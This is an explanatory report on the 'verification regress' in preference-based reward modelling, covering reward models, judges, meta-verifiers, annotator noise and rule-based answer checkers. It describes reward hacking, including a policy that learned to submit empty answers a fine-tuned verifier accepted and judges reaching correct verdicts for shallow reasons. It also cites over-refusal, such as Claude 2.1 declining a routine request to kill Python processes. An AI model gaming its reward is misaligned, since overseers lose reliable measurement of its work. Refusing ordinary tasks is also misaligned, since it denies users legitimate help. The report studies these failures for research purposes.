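# The recursive verifier problem in preference-based reward modelling: why each check on a reward seems to need another check

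## Reward models, reward checks and how the regress arises

The recursive verifier problem arises when language models are trained on rewards that stand in for human preferences. The model writes answers, another component scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores can be wrong, so developers check them, but the check can be wrong too. If nobody can rely on a check until something else has checked it, then either the checking never ends or people must keep supplying the judgements that the automatic scores exist to replace. *DUAL RM* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Matryoshka Doll Problem", after the nested Russian dolls, and a plainer name is the verification regress.

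### From a preference to a number

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Researchers call this language model the policy.

Reward models are trained on preference labels, which record which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert presents such labels as the fallback for questions with no correct answer, such as which of two short poems about a goldfish is better. Annotators often grade the comparison on a scale. An early scale at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had eight points and no way to record a tie. Developers then usually discard the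 grades and keep only which answer was preferred. The method relies on the fact that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either.

To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

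$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the penalty −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs. The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect training most. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. The labels also constrain the model only on the kinds of answers people have compared. Liang and colleagues concede that such models often fail on material unlike their training data.

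A discriminative reward model is a language model with a small extra component that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. A judge, also called a generative reward model, takes in the prompt and the answers, writes out reasoning, and ends with a verdict or a score. Lambert reprints the instructions for one influential judge, which tell it to ignore the length of the answers, their order and the names of the assistants that wrote them. Each instruction seems to be a response to a bias that somebody had already found. Unlike a single number, the written reasoning gives a person something to inspect. It is also one more thing that can be wrong, since a judge may reach the right verdict for bad reasons.

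Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of two training methods that recur in this literature, trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against a frozen copy of the policy from before training.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer i receives a score rᵢ. Its "advantage" is (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, computed over the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Basic DPO can train on a fixed set of labels, but GRPO needs a score for every new answer, and people have read almost none of these answers.

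The policy is the lowest level. The next level is a verifier, which decides whether an answer deserves reward. It can be a reward model, a judge, a program or a person. Above that, a meta-verifier decides whether the verifier's output is right. The study of meta-verifiers is fairly new. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that researchers widely use models to assess other systems but rarely scrutinise the assessments.

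*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a report on training a model to write mathematical proofs, gives a concrete reason to check the verifier itself. Its verifier listed the flaws in a proof and assigned a grade, and the training rewarded it for matching experts' grades. It could therefore earn full reward for grading a flawed proof correctly, even if it had invented the flaws it listed. The developers trained a meta-verifier to check whether those flaws existed. The meta-verifier was also a trained model, so the question of whether its judgments are reliable arises again.

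### Two regresses under one name

In their abstract, Liang and colleagues describe "a recursive dependency where each reward verifier requires a meta-verifier", which leads to continuing and costly human annotation. A diagram in the appendix shows that people have to verify both the reward and the meta-reward, either by labelling training data or by evaluating performance. The text beside the diagram describes a different problem, in which a developer notices bad behaviour in the policy and adds a constraint to the reward to suppress it, but the constraint introduces its own bias, which then requires another constraint. Liang and colleagues treat the two as one problem, but they are better kept apart because they have different causes and fixing one may not help with the other.

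This report calls the version of the regress in the abstract the trust regress. It concerns justification, and it exists even if training has stopped permanently. Someone with a set of answers that a verifier accepted wants to know how far to trust the verifier. Any evidence comes from another check, whose reliability is open to the same doubt.

The appendix's version, the repair regress, happens over time and needs a policy that is still training. It starts from reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure. This requires no intent, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores well. If long, confident answers score well without being more useful, the policy's answers get longer and more confident. Lambert also mentions policies that repeat rare words because an accident of the reward model's training gave those words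 high scores. He distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. In reward hacking, the policy improves at the measured task, even on new examples, but that task is not the intended one.

A 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which Lambert reproduces, shows the drift. They split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one model while tracking its score on the other. At around 150,000 training samples, gains on the model used for training stopped carrying over to the other. The design can catch only errors specific to one half of the data. If annotators in both halves favoured flattery, both reward models would score it highly, and the policy's two scores would rise together.

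The refusals of 2023 look like a case in which one fix created the need for another. Developers had trained chat models to turn down dangerous requests, and several prominent models began to refuse harmless ones because of single words. When a user asked Claude 2.1 how to kill all Python processes on a server, a routine task, the model treated this as a request to harm systems and declined. Researchers then built benchmarks for over-refusal, and developers revised the training data. Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone, since deployment settings and the developers' own guidelines also shaped those answers. The case therefore fits the pattern but does not establish the mechanism that Liang and colleagues describe.

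The two regresses are distinct. Suppose an infallible referee certified that a reward model had ranked every one of this month's answers correctly. That would settle the question of trust for those answers, but it would not stop the repair regress, because the next round of training would move the policy to answers the referee never saw. A developer can also patch a reward for years by reading outputs and fixing whatever looks bad, without ever building a meta-verifier. In practice the two regresses reinforce each other, because every repair adds a component that someone must decide whether to trust, while further training weakens the grounds for trusting the old ones.

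Liang and colleagues argue for this picture but do not measure it, and they give no figures for how many labels each added level requires. They also state their case more strongly than they need to. A developer who doubts a verifier does not have to add a meta-verifier, since people can audit the verifier's decisions directly. But the developer must still either get evidence from outside the system or take something on trust.

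### Six hundred accepted answers

In an invented example, a verifier accepts 600 answers, of which 540 are right and 60 are wrong, but nobody knows this yet. People audit 100 of the accepted answers, chosen at random, and find 10 wrong. They estimate an error rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16% by the usual approximation. The audit took 100 human judgements, and the interval still allows for anywhere from about 25 to 95 wrong answers in the training data.

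The developer decides that a 10% error rate is too high and adds a meta-verifier, which re-examines all 600 answers and rejects some. If it wrongly rejects 54 of the 540 right answers (10%), the benefit depends on how many of the 60 wrong ones it catches.

| | Wrong answers kept | Right answers kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| Meta-verifier catches 80% of the wrong answers | 12 | 486 | 2.4% |
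| Meta-verifier catches 20% of the wrong answers | 48 | 486 | 9.0% |

The bottom row shows the result when the meta-verifier shares the verifier's blind spots. If both come from similar models with similar training, the meta-verifier will tend to wrongly accept the same arguments as the verifier. The developer has then paid for a second model and lost 54 good answers to gain one percentage point.

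A poor meta-verifier is hard to distinguish from a good one by its rejections and written reasons alone. In the bad case, the meta-verifier rejects 66 answers, 12 wrong and 54 right. A far better meta-verifier could also reject 66 answers, 48 wrong and 18 right, and leave an error rate of about 2.2%. The written reasons may sound equally confident in both cases. Only labels from a source that does not share the same blind spots can show which case holds. Even with such labels, a small audit may leave doubt. A sample of 100 surviving answers would contain about two errors on average in the good case and nine in the bad one, a difference that would usually, but not always, show up in the sample.

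*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) puts the same point as a formal criterion. It deals with agents that store their past attempts with scores that have drifted too high. The obvious remedy is to have another model re-grade the store, preferably a stronger one or one from a different company. A usable re-grader's scores must correlate strongly with true quality, and its errors must correlate little with the bias in the original scores. A stronger model is more likely to meet the first condition, but it won't necessarily meet the second. The experimenters could compute both correlations because they had the true quality of each stored attempt, which they withheld from the re-graders, but a developer without those values can't.

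Suppose the audit goes well. The 12 wrong answers that remain got past both checks, and training now rewards them exactly as it rewards the 486 right ones. If they have something in common, such as a persuasive way of skipping a hard step, the next version of the policy may produce more of it. The verifier's error rate and the meta-verifier's catch rate were both measured on the old policy's answers. Neither is guaranteed to hold for the new ones, and finding out how much they have changed requires another audit.

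### Where a chain of checks can go

If we keep asking what justifies each check, the chain of answers must stop at something people accept without a further check, return to something already in the chain, or continue forever. Philosophers have long faced the same three options for chains of reasons.

Most working systems stop adding checks at some point, which may be a human label, an answer key or a program that tests whether code runs. Stopping is reasonable if the final check is reliable enough, but human preference labels are less reliable than the phrase "ground truth" suggests. Lambert points out that the justification for reducing preferences to a single score comes from a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem says that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms can be treated as maximising one numerical quantity. One axiom is that a person who prefers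 A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In his view, essentially none of the axioms holds for the preferences that developers collect. People's preferences drift, even during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and mix tone, accuracy, length and taste into one choice. He calls a reward model's accuracy at predicting labels "a proxy for a proxy". For a question like which poem is better, though, there may be no firmer check than a human label.

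A loop is easy to build by accident. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns about a common case, in which a judge supplies the training reward and a judge from the same family carries out the final evaluation. Because the policy has been trained to produce what that family scores highly, a good result is close to guaranteed and is little evidence of quality. The paper recommends evaluating with an unrelated judge, human labels held back from training, or a measurable proxy for quality. A loop can still be informative, because agreement between two checks is evidence if they fail in different ways. Whether they do is the same question that arose with the 600 answers, and it cannot be answered from within the loop.

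The remaining option is to keep adding levels, which can work if their errors are unrelated. Adding a second meta-verifier above the good one in the example, with the same rates and with errors unrelated to those of the levels below, cuts the share of wrong answers from 2.4% to about 0.5%. A few such levels would be enough for most purposes, though each would reject a tenth of the right answers that reach it. The regress becomes harmful when each new level repeats the blind spots of those below. The error rate then hardly falls however many levels are added, and finding out whether it has fallen takes human labels at every level.

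Claims to have broken the chain can therefore mean different things. The strongest is that no human labels are used anywhere, whether to train the verifier, to train whatever checks it, or to test the result. The chain of checks would then have to end at something other than human judgement or run in a loop. A more modest claim is that labels are used only at the start. People label one dataset, a reward model learns from it, and everything afterwards runs without them. This removes the recurring cost but relies on the first labels still applying to answers the policy produces later. The weakest claim is that people supply fewer labels in each round, as when they audit 100 of 600 answers instead of reading them all. The system still depends on people, but labelling costs less, which may be all a developer needs. Liang and colleagues object to continuing human annotation in their abstract,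 but in their limitations section they write that developers should go on collecting preference data to correct and improve the model.

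## Judges trained to match human preference labels

One way to end the chain of checks is to stop at the human preference label. The judge compares two answers and receives a reward if its verdict matches the label. A few lines of code can apply this rule and hardly need checking, so whether the reward can be trusted depends entirely on the label.

### How RM-R1 and J1 learn to judge

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges of 7 to 32 billion parameters in this way. They instructed the judge to sort each prompt into one of two types. For a chat prompt, the judge writes a weighted list of criteria and compares the answers against it. For a maths or coding problem, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 otherwise. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a similar family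 of judges at Meta, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Both systems use GRPO, which standardises rewards within each group, so it should make no difference whether a judgement that doesn't match the label scores −1 or 0. RM-R1 samples seven judgements of each pair. If five match the label, each of the five gets an advantage of about +0.63, whether its reasoning was careful or nonsense, and each of the other two gets about −1.58. If all seven match, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

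RM-R1's roughly 72,000 training pairs come mostly from Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a public dataset that covers chat, safety, maths and code. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of the dataset, every rejected answer contained a formatting marker that opens a speaker's turn, and no preferred answer did. They dropped that portion. The reward rule could not have exposed the problem, because a judge that only looked for the marker would have earned full reward on all those pairs.

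The labels also shaped the reasoning that the judge learned to imitate. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of RM-R1 on just under 9,000 written judgements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, and about a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict. The researchers gave these drafts, about 2,000 in all, to OpenAI's o3 along with the correct answer, and o3 wrote new reasoning to support it.

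The best RM-R1 model averaged 81.5% accuracy over three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the strongest earlier reward model, which was more than twice its size. Much of the gain came from the label-matching reward, which by itself raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 85.8% to 89.5% on one benchmark. The structured instructions and written judgements together added another two points.

J1's training data contain no human preference labels. For 17,000 real user prompts, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer counted as the worse one. For another 5,000 prompts, all maths problems, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result. These labels are easy to produce, but they cover only whether an answer addresses the question asked or reaches the right result, which is only part of what people prefer. The gap is visible in J1's results. Training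 raised the 70-billion-parameter judge from 65.7% to 72.9% on 12,700 pairs with an objectively correct answer, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on 10,200 pairs labelled by the votes of real users. The 8-billion-parameter judge gained about four points on the user votes, from a much lower start.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, which rewards the judge only if it picks the better answer in both orders. Under the simple rule, a judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time and so earns half the available reward. The stricter rule needs no extra labels, since swapping the answers swaps the correct verdict. With it, the share of pairs that the smaller judge got right in both orders rose from 39% to 44%, while its accuracy in a single order stayed at 58 to 59%. A judge tossing a coin would be right in both orders 25% of the time. Even the larger judge, trained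 on both orders but without the stricter rule, changed its verdict on 22% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Position bias is only one kind of bad reasoning that can receive full reward. Suppose a judge reasons soundly on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right on 80%, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that rewarding correct outcomes works better for maths than for judging because bad reasoning rarely produces the right number but can easily pick the right answer out of two.

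They tested the claim on HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right verdict, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one of the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 models. These numbers are rough because "flawed" means that the critique did not match the annotator's, and annotators can overlook good reasons too. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the matching, including for its own critiques.

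In a small test in the same paper, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or not and asked models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 right unaided and 45 when it could compare the main points with a human critique. GPT-4o mini got 13 right unaided, far worse than guessing, and 36 with the human critique. The sample is too small to settle much, but the large gaps suggest that a model is a much better meta-verifier when a person has already written down the reasons.

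Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasoning worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split annotators' explanations into separate points and counted how many also appeared in a judge's reasoning. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotator preferred the second of two sets and gave four reasons, including that the first set left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same set, but because it had emojis, clear labels and a heading that described the advertisements as within the limit. It gave none of the annotator's four reasons, while the larger o3 gave three. Training on verdicts alone would still have given o3-mini full reward.

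Over the whole test set, a judge trained only on verdicts recovered 21% of the points humans made, down from 25% before training. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Verdict accuracy did not reveal this change, because it rose during training almost exactly as it did for a judge also rewarded for its reasons. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. A hidden goal isn't needed to explain these results, because checking the character count takes more work than praising the emojis and earns the same reward.

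Both 2026 papers respond by also rewarding judges for matching the human explanation. This is a looser version of DeepSeekMath-V2's check on whether the reported flaws in a proof are real. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calculates the reward by multiplying a score for the verdict by a score for the reasons. Judges trained this way recovered 37% of the points in the human explanations. On creative writing, which the training data did not cover, they recovered 25%, barely more than before training, while training on verdicts alone had reduced the figure to 17%. Rewarding only the reasons led the judge to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

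These judges also seem to train better policies. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a policy trained with the critique-matching judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with a verdict-only judge and lost 39%. Four language models decided those comparisons, and the margin ranged from 5 to 23 points depending on which one was judging. All four favoured the same policy, but their agreement may reflect shared biases.

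This method requires people to write explanations, not just pick a winner. Because human critiques are limited, the same paper trains a meta-verifier on the pairs that have them and uses it to score the judge's critiques on pairs that don't. A frozen meta-verifier became less accurate as the judge's writing changed during training, so the researchers updated theirs at every step. This is the repair regress on a small scale, but it needed no new human work because the human critiques concern fixed pairs of answers, and a model can compare them with whatever the judge writes next. New answers from a new policy would still lack human critiques.

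### What 80% agreement means for a label

If human preference labels are the final authority, their error rate matters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the 80 questions in the MT-Bench test. It defines agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen graders agree on a randomly chosen question. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) reports that human graders agreed about 80% of the time.

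Suppose each question has a true preference and each annotator matches it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.6}}{2} \approx 0.89$$

A judge that always picks the better answer would therefore match only about 89% of single labels. Training on the other labels, about one in nine, would reward a judge for picking the worse answer.

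The calculation assumes that there are two options, that annotators err independently, and that p is the same for every annotator and question. The number of options hardly matters. Corrada-Emmanuel describes the 80% as covering three grades, including ties, and if wrong grades split evenly between the other two options, p is still about 0.89. The other assumptions are less likely to hold, and relaxing them usually lowers the figure, so 89% is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. If annotators always agree on 60% of questions and choose at random on the rest, they still agree 80% of the time, but a perfect judge matches only 80% of their labels. If a confident tone misleads many annotators at once, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, then 80% agreement implies that p is about 0.83.

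Shared errors also allow a judge to score higher than one that always chooses the better answer. If annotators tend to be swayed by confident prose, a judge that has learned the same bias will match more of their labels and earn more reward. Random errors are less harmful and mostly slow learning, because right labels outnumber wrong ones by about eight to one.

Using more annotators reduces random error. If each annotator is right 89% of the time (p = 0.89) and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 96% of the time, at three times the cost. Some material is harder to label. For a creative-writing test in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, three people annotated each of 350 examples, and the researchers kept only the 207 (59%) on which all three agreed. Under the same assumptions, all three would agree on 70%.

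### Stretching human labels over 40 million pairs

Collecting three votes on every pair would be very expensive for the largest preference datasets. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead focused human effort where a reward model was making mistakes. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after curation.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, people labelled a "gold" set under a strict protocol. They could consult language models and search engines, and had to use a search engine for factual claims, but they made the final judgement themselves. They also corrected the model-written notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain. Language models labelled a separate "silver" set. A discriminative reward model was trained on the silver labels and checked against the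 gold labels to find where it failed.

In the next round, the system fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool for each gold pair that the reward model had ranked wrongly. For each pair the model had ranked correctly, the system fetched fewer as the model's confidence rose, from four at 60% to one at 95%. Several language models then voted on how to label each new pair, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The system therefore used human labels both to test the reward model and to guide the language models that labelled its training data.

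The second stage covered most of the data, tens of millions of pairs, and applied a standard learned from people without any human annotation of the pairs themselves. If the best reward model from the first stage confidently agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair was left unchanged. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified data, also helped decide which pairs to keep. Such a filter should remove many random labelling errors, because a trained model is unlikely to reproduce them. It is much weaker against errors the reward model has learned, because the model then agrees with the wrong label.

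An 8-billion-parameter model from the series still averaged 79.3% over seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. The smaller model used the ordinary Bradley–Terry objective, so the improvement probably came more from the data than from the training method. Liang and colleagues later used another model from the series as the scorer in their system.

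### Benchmarks as a check on the judge

All these accuracy figures come from benchmarks, which are simple meta-verifiers. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used one, consists of prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. People checked the labels by hand, and many pairs have a clear difference, such as working code against buggy code, so models can score 95% on it despite the 89% limit for ordinary single labels. The score is the share of pairs on which the model prefers the chosen answer. The training reward measures the same thing, so a judge that is right for bad reasons scores well on both.

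There is only weak evidence that reward models with high RewardBench scores train good policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that RewardBench scores rose with scores on newer benchmarks overall. But between about 80% and the low 90s, a higher RewardBench score went with better, worse or unchanged results elsewhere. They also found that 16 of the 20 top models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the top of the ranking contains fewer independent cases than it seems to.

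One likely reason is that a benchmark counts every error equally, but some errors matter much more in policy training. A reward model can rank 95% of a fixed set of pairs correctly and still badly overrate one style of answer. That flaw lowers its benchmark score by a few points at most, but it makes reward hacking possible.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from new prompts written by people. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes most of its 1,865 cases as pairing one good answer with three worse ones, so guessing scores 25% on those rather than 50%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and Malik and colleagues report that the scores correlate highly with downstream performance. The original benchmark also looked informative until reward models improved, so researchers will need to measure the correlation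 again as models approach the maximum score on the new one.

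## Programs that check answers against a reference

Grading a maths problem with a known answer seems to need neither a preference label nor a judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the policy writes a solution, and a program extracts the final answer, compares it with a stored reference, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding tasks, the program runs the policy's code against a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, explain that this reward is appealing because it is cheap, it needs no new human annotation, and many researchers have assumed that it is hard to game.

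People still supply the reference answers, but each reference can be used to check every answer the policy writes to that question, whereas a preference label covers only the two answers it compares. For questions that have a reference answer, no further check is needed if the reference is right and the program compares answers to it correctly.

Neither condition is safe to assume. Gupta and Joshi cite audits that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and in 62% of a sample of database-query problems. Even a formal proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem.

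Answer keys also take more work to write when a task has no short answer. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 800 scenarios in a simulated smartphone, and for each scenario people wrote down the actions a successful agent must take. The checker compares most details exactly and uses a language model to check free text. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs the checker accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct runs. For a language-model judge alone, the figures were 53% and 83%.

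### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse policy

Programs that match answers against a reference err mostly by rejecting correct ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers on solutions from a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Almost every answer the verifiers accepted was correct. But the simplest verifier, which mainly compares text, accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and the other two, which can parse mathematical notation, accepted 92 to 93%. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. The verifiers wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms. On a general-science dataset, the three verifiers accepted only 35 to 58% of correct answers.

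A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid in which rules are applied first and a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecks only the answers they reject. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a maths dataset. With the hybrid, the policy's best average over six benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

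They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. The change looked minor in the hybrid, which accepted 96.8% of the right answers in a fixed DeepScaleR set with the original model and 97.3% with the fine-tuned one. More than 98% of the hybrid's acceptances were right in both cases.

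The two verifiers had very different effects in training. After about 450 iterations with the fine-tuned one, the training reward rose sharply, diverging from the reward that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave to the same policy's answers. Late in the run, GPT-4o's reward fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit answers that the verifier accepted even though they had no mathematical content. Benchmark accuracy also fell, and the run's best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely better than with the rules alone. After a similar run on the science data, the policy scored 35.9% on a set of graduate-level questions, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

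Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers directly, using 13 kinds of empty or misleading answer to 471 problems. The original small model, which the policy had not exploited, accepted more than 20% of the answers for several of these kinds. Its clean training run therefore showed only that this policy had not found the weakness, and a stronger policy might. xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict without written reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of the answers for each of the main kinds. Huang and colleagues suspect that written reasoning makes a verifier easier to mislead, because the answer can steer the reasoning before the verdict. If they are right, written reasoning makes a verifier easier for a policy to exploit, even though it also makes the verifier easier for people to inspect.

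### What checked GPT-4o

GPT-4o served as the meta-verifier in this experiment. At each checkpoint, it judged whether the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions matched the references. To check GPT-4o itself, two volunteers independently labelled 1,000 answers from five datasets using the same instructions. GPT-4o's agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. High agreement is plausible, because deciding whether an answer matches a reference is much easier than deciding which of two poems is better.

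However, those 1,000 answers came from ordinary models, not from a policy that had learned to fool a verifier. They give little evidence about how accurately GPT-4o judges the strange answers that appeared after iteration 450, when its judgments mattered most. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which GPT-4o accepted similarly empty answers 14.6% of the time on average.

GPT-4o's labels had also determined which examples were used to fine-tune the exploited verifier. The comparison could not have revealed a weakness that both models shared. In this run the two rewards diverged, so GPT-4o cannot have shared most of the weakness. The fall in benchmark accuracy supports the same conclusion without relying on GPT-4o, because accuracy was measured against answer keys. The comparison is less informative when the two rewards agree. In a later run with xVerify, they stayed within 0.004 of each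 other, which is reassuring only to the extent that GPT-4o would have detected a problem.

### Certifying a verifier's mistakes without a referee

Finding a verifier's mistakes normally takes a person or a better model to say which verdicts were wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by constructing cases whose correct verdict is known in advance. The method rewrites a reference answer, such as 1/2, without changing its meaning, for instance as 0.5 or with a full stop at the end. A verifier that rejects the rewrite has made a mistake. The method also makes rewrites that change the meaning, for instance by adding 1 to a number, and a verifier that accepts one of these has produced a false positive. The reference doesn't have to be the right answer to the original question, because the method tests only the comparison.

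Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. Two of the verifiers were configurations of math-verify, the rule-based library in Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier.

| Verifier | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
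| Cascade that compares text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions (52%) |
| math-verify, default settings | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

The two configurations of math-verify disagreed on half of the rewrites. A trailing full stop or line break was often enough to turn an acceptance into a rejection, which is far easier to fix than mathematical parsing. Some failures concerned the mathematics. The default math-verify rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets, and the text normaliser rejected 35.1% of rewritten square roots and 25.4% of conversions between fractions and decimals. The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent rewrites, including all the sets, and accepted the rest.

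The cascade also accepted wrong answers, because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. When an answer was off by one, the cascade always rejected it if the reference was below 10,000 and always accepted it otherwise. This threshold can't be inferred from the overall false-positive rate on off-by-one answers, which was 16%.

The percentages depend on the mix of test cases. Xin wrote 2,000 synthetic reference answers, and the rest came from real datasets. On the real ones, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade narrowly overtook the text normaliser. Real policies also don't produce these rewrites in equal proportions, so the figures are not error rates for a training run.

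People still have to decide which rewrites preserve meaning and which forms each verifier claims to handle. Xin calls the choice of forms a judgement call and published the list so that others could dispute it. But people make these decisions only once, and the decisions cover hundreds of thousands of verdicts and remain valid when the policy changes. This nearly ends the trust regress for the narrow question of whether two expressions mean the same thing.

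### Correcting rewards for a known error rate

Developers who can't fix a verifier may still be able to correct for its errors. Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that the verifier rewards a wrong answer, and b the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a right one. Let r\* be the true reward, 1 or 0, and R the reward that the verifier gives. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, the expected observed reward is:

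$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid r^*] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

If a program accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, a wrong answer earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b. The gap between them therefore shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the gap is 0.7, so the policy still learns in the right direction, but from a weaker signal. If a + b = 1, the reward carries no information, and if the sum is larger, wrong answers earn more than right ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues analysed when noise only slows learning and when it reverses it in *Rate or Fate?*, and the dividing line in their model is a + b = 1.

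El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, turn the formula round to get a corrected reward:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R-a}{1-a-b}$$

With the same rates, an observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A right answer receives 1.29 in 80% of cases and −0.14 in the other 20%, which averages to 1. A wrong answer receives 1.29 in 10% of cases and −0.14 in the other 90%, which averages to 0. The errors therefore cancel on average, although individual rewards are still wrong.

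In ordinary GRPO this correction has no effect, because standardising rewards within each group gives the same advantages for R and for the corrected reward. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore change the standardisation: they either don't divide by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of the true reward's standard deviation. In the variant without division, if a and b are the same for every prompt, subtracting the mean removes a and leaves every advantage multiplied by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, which may help, but it does not identify which verdicts were wrong.

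In tests with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the correction raised a 0.6-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 69.4% to 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for clean rewards. A 1-billion-parameter policy rose from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with clean rewards, so the correction must have done something besides removing noise. With real reward models, whose error rates the researchers had to estimate, the gains were up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in code.

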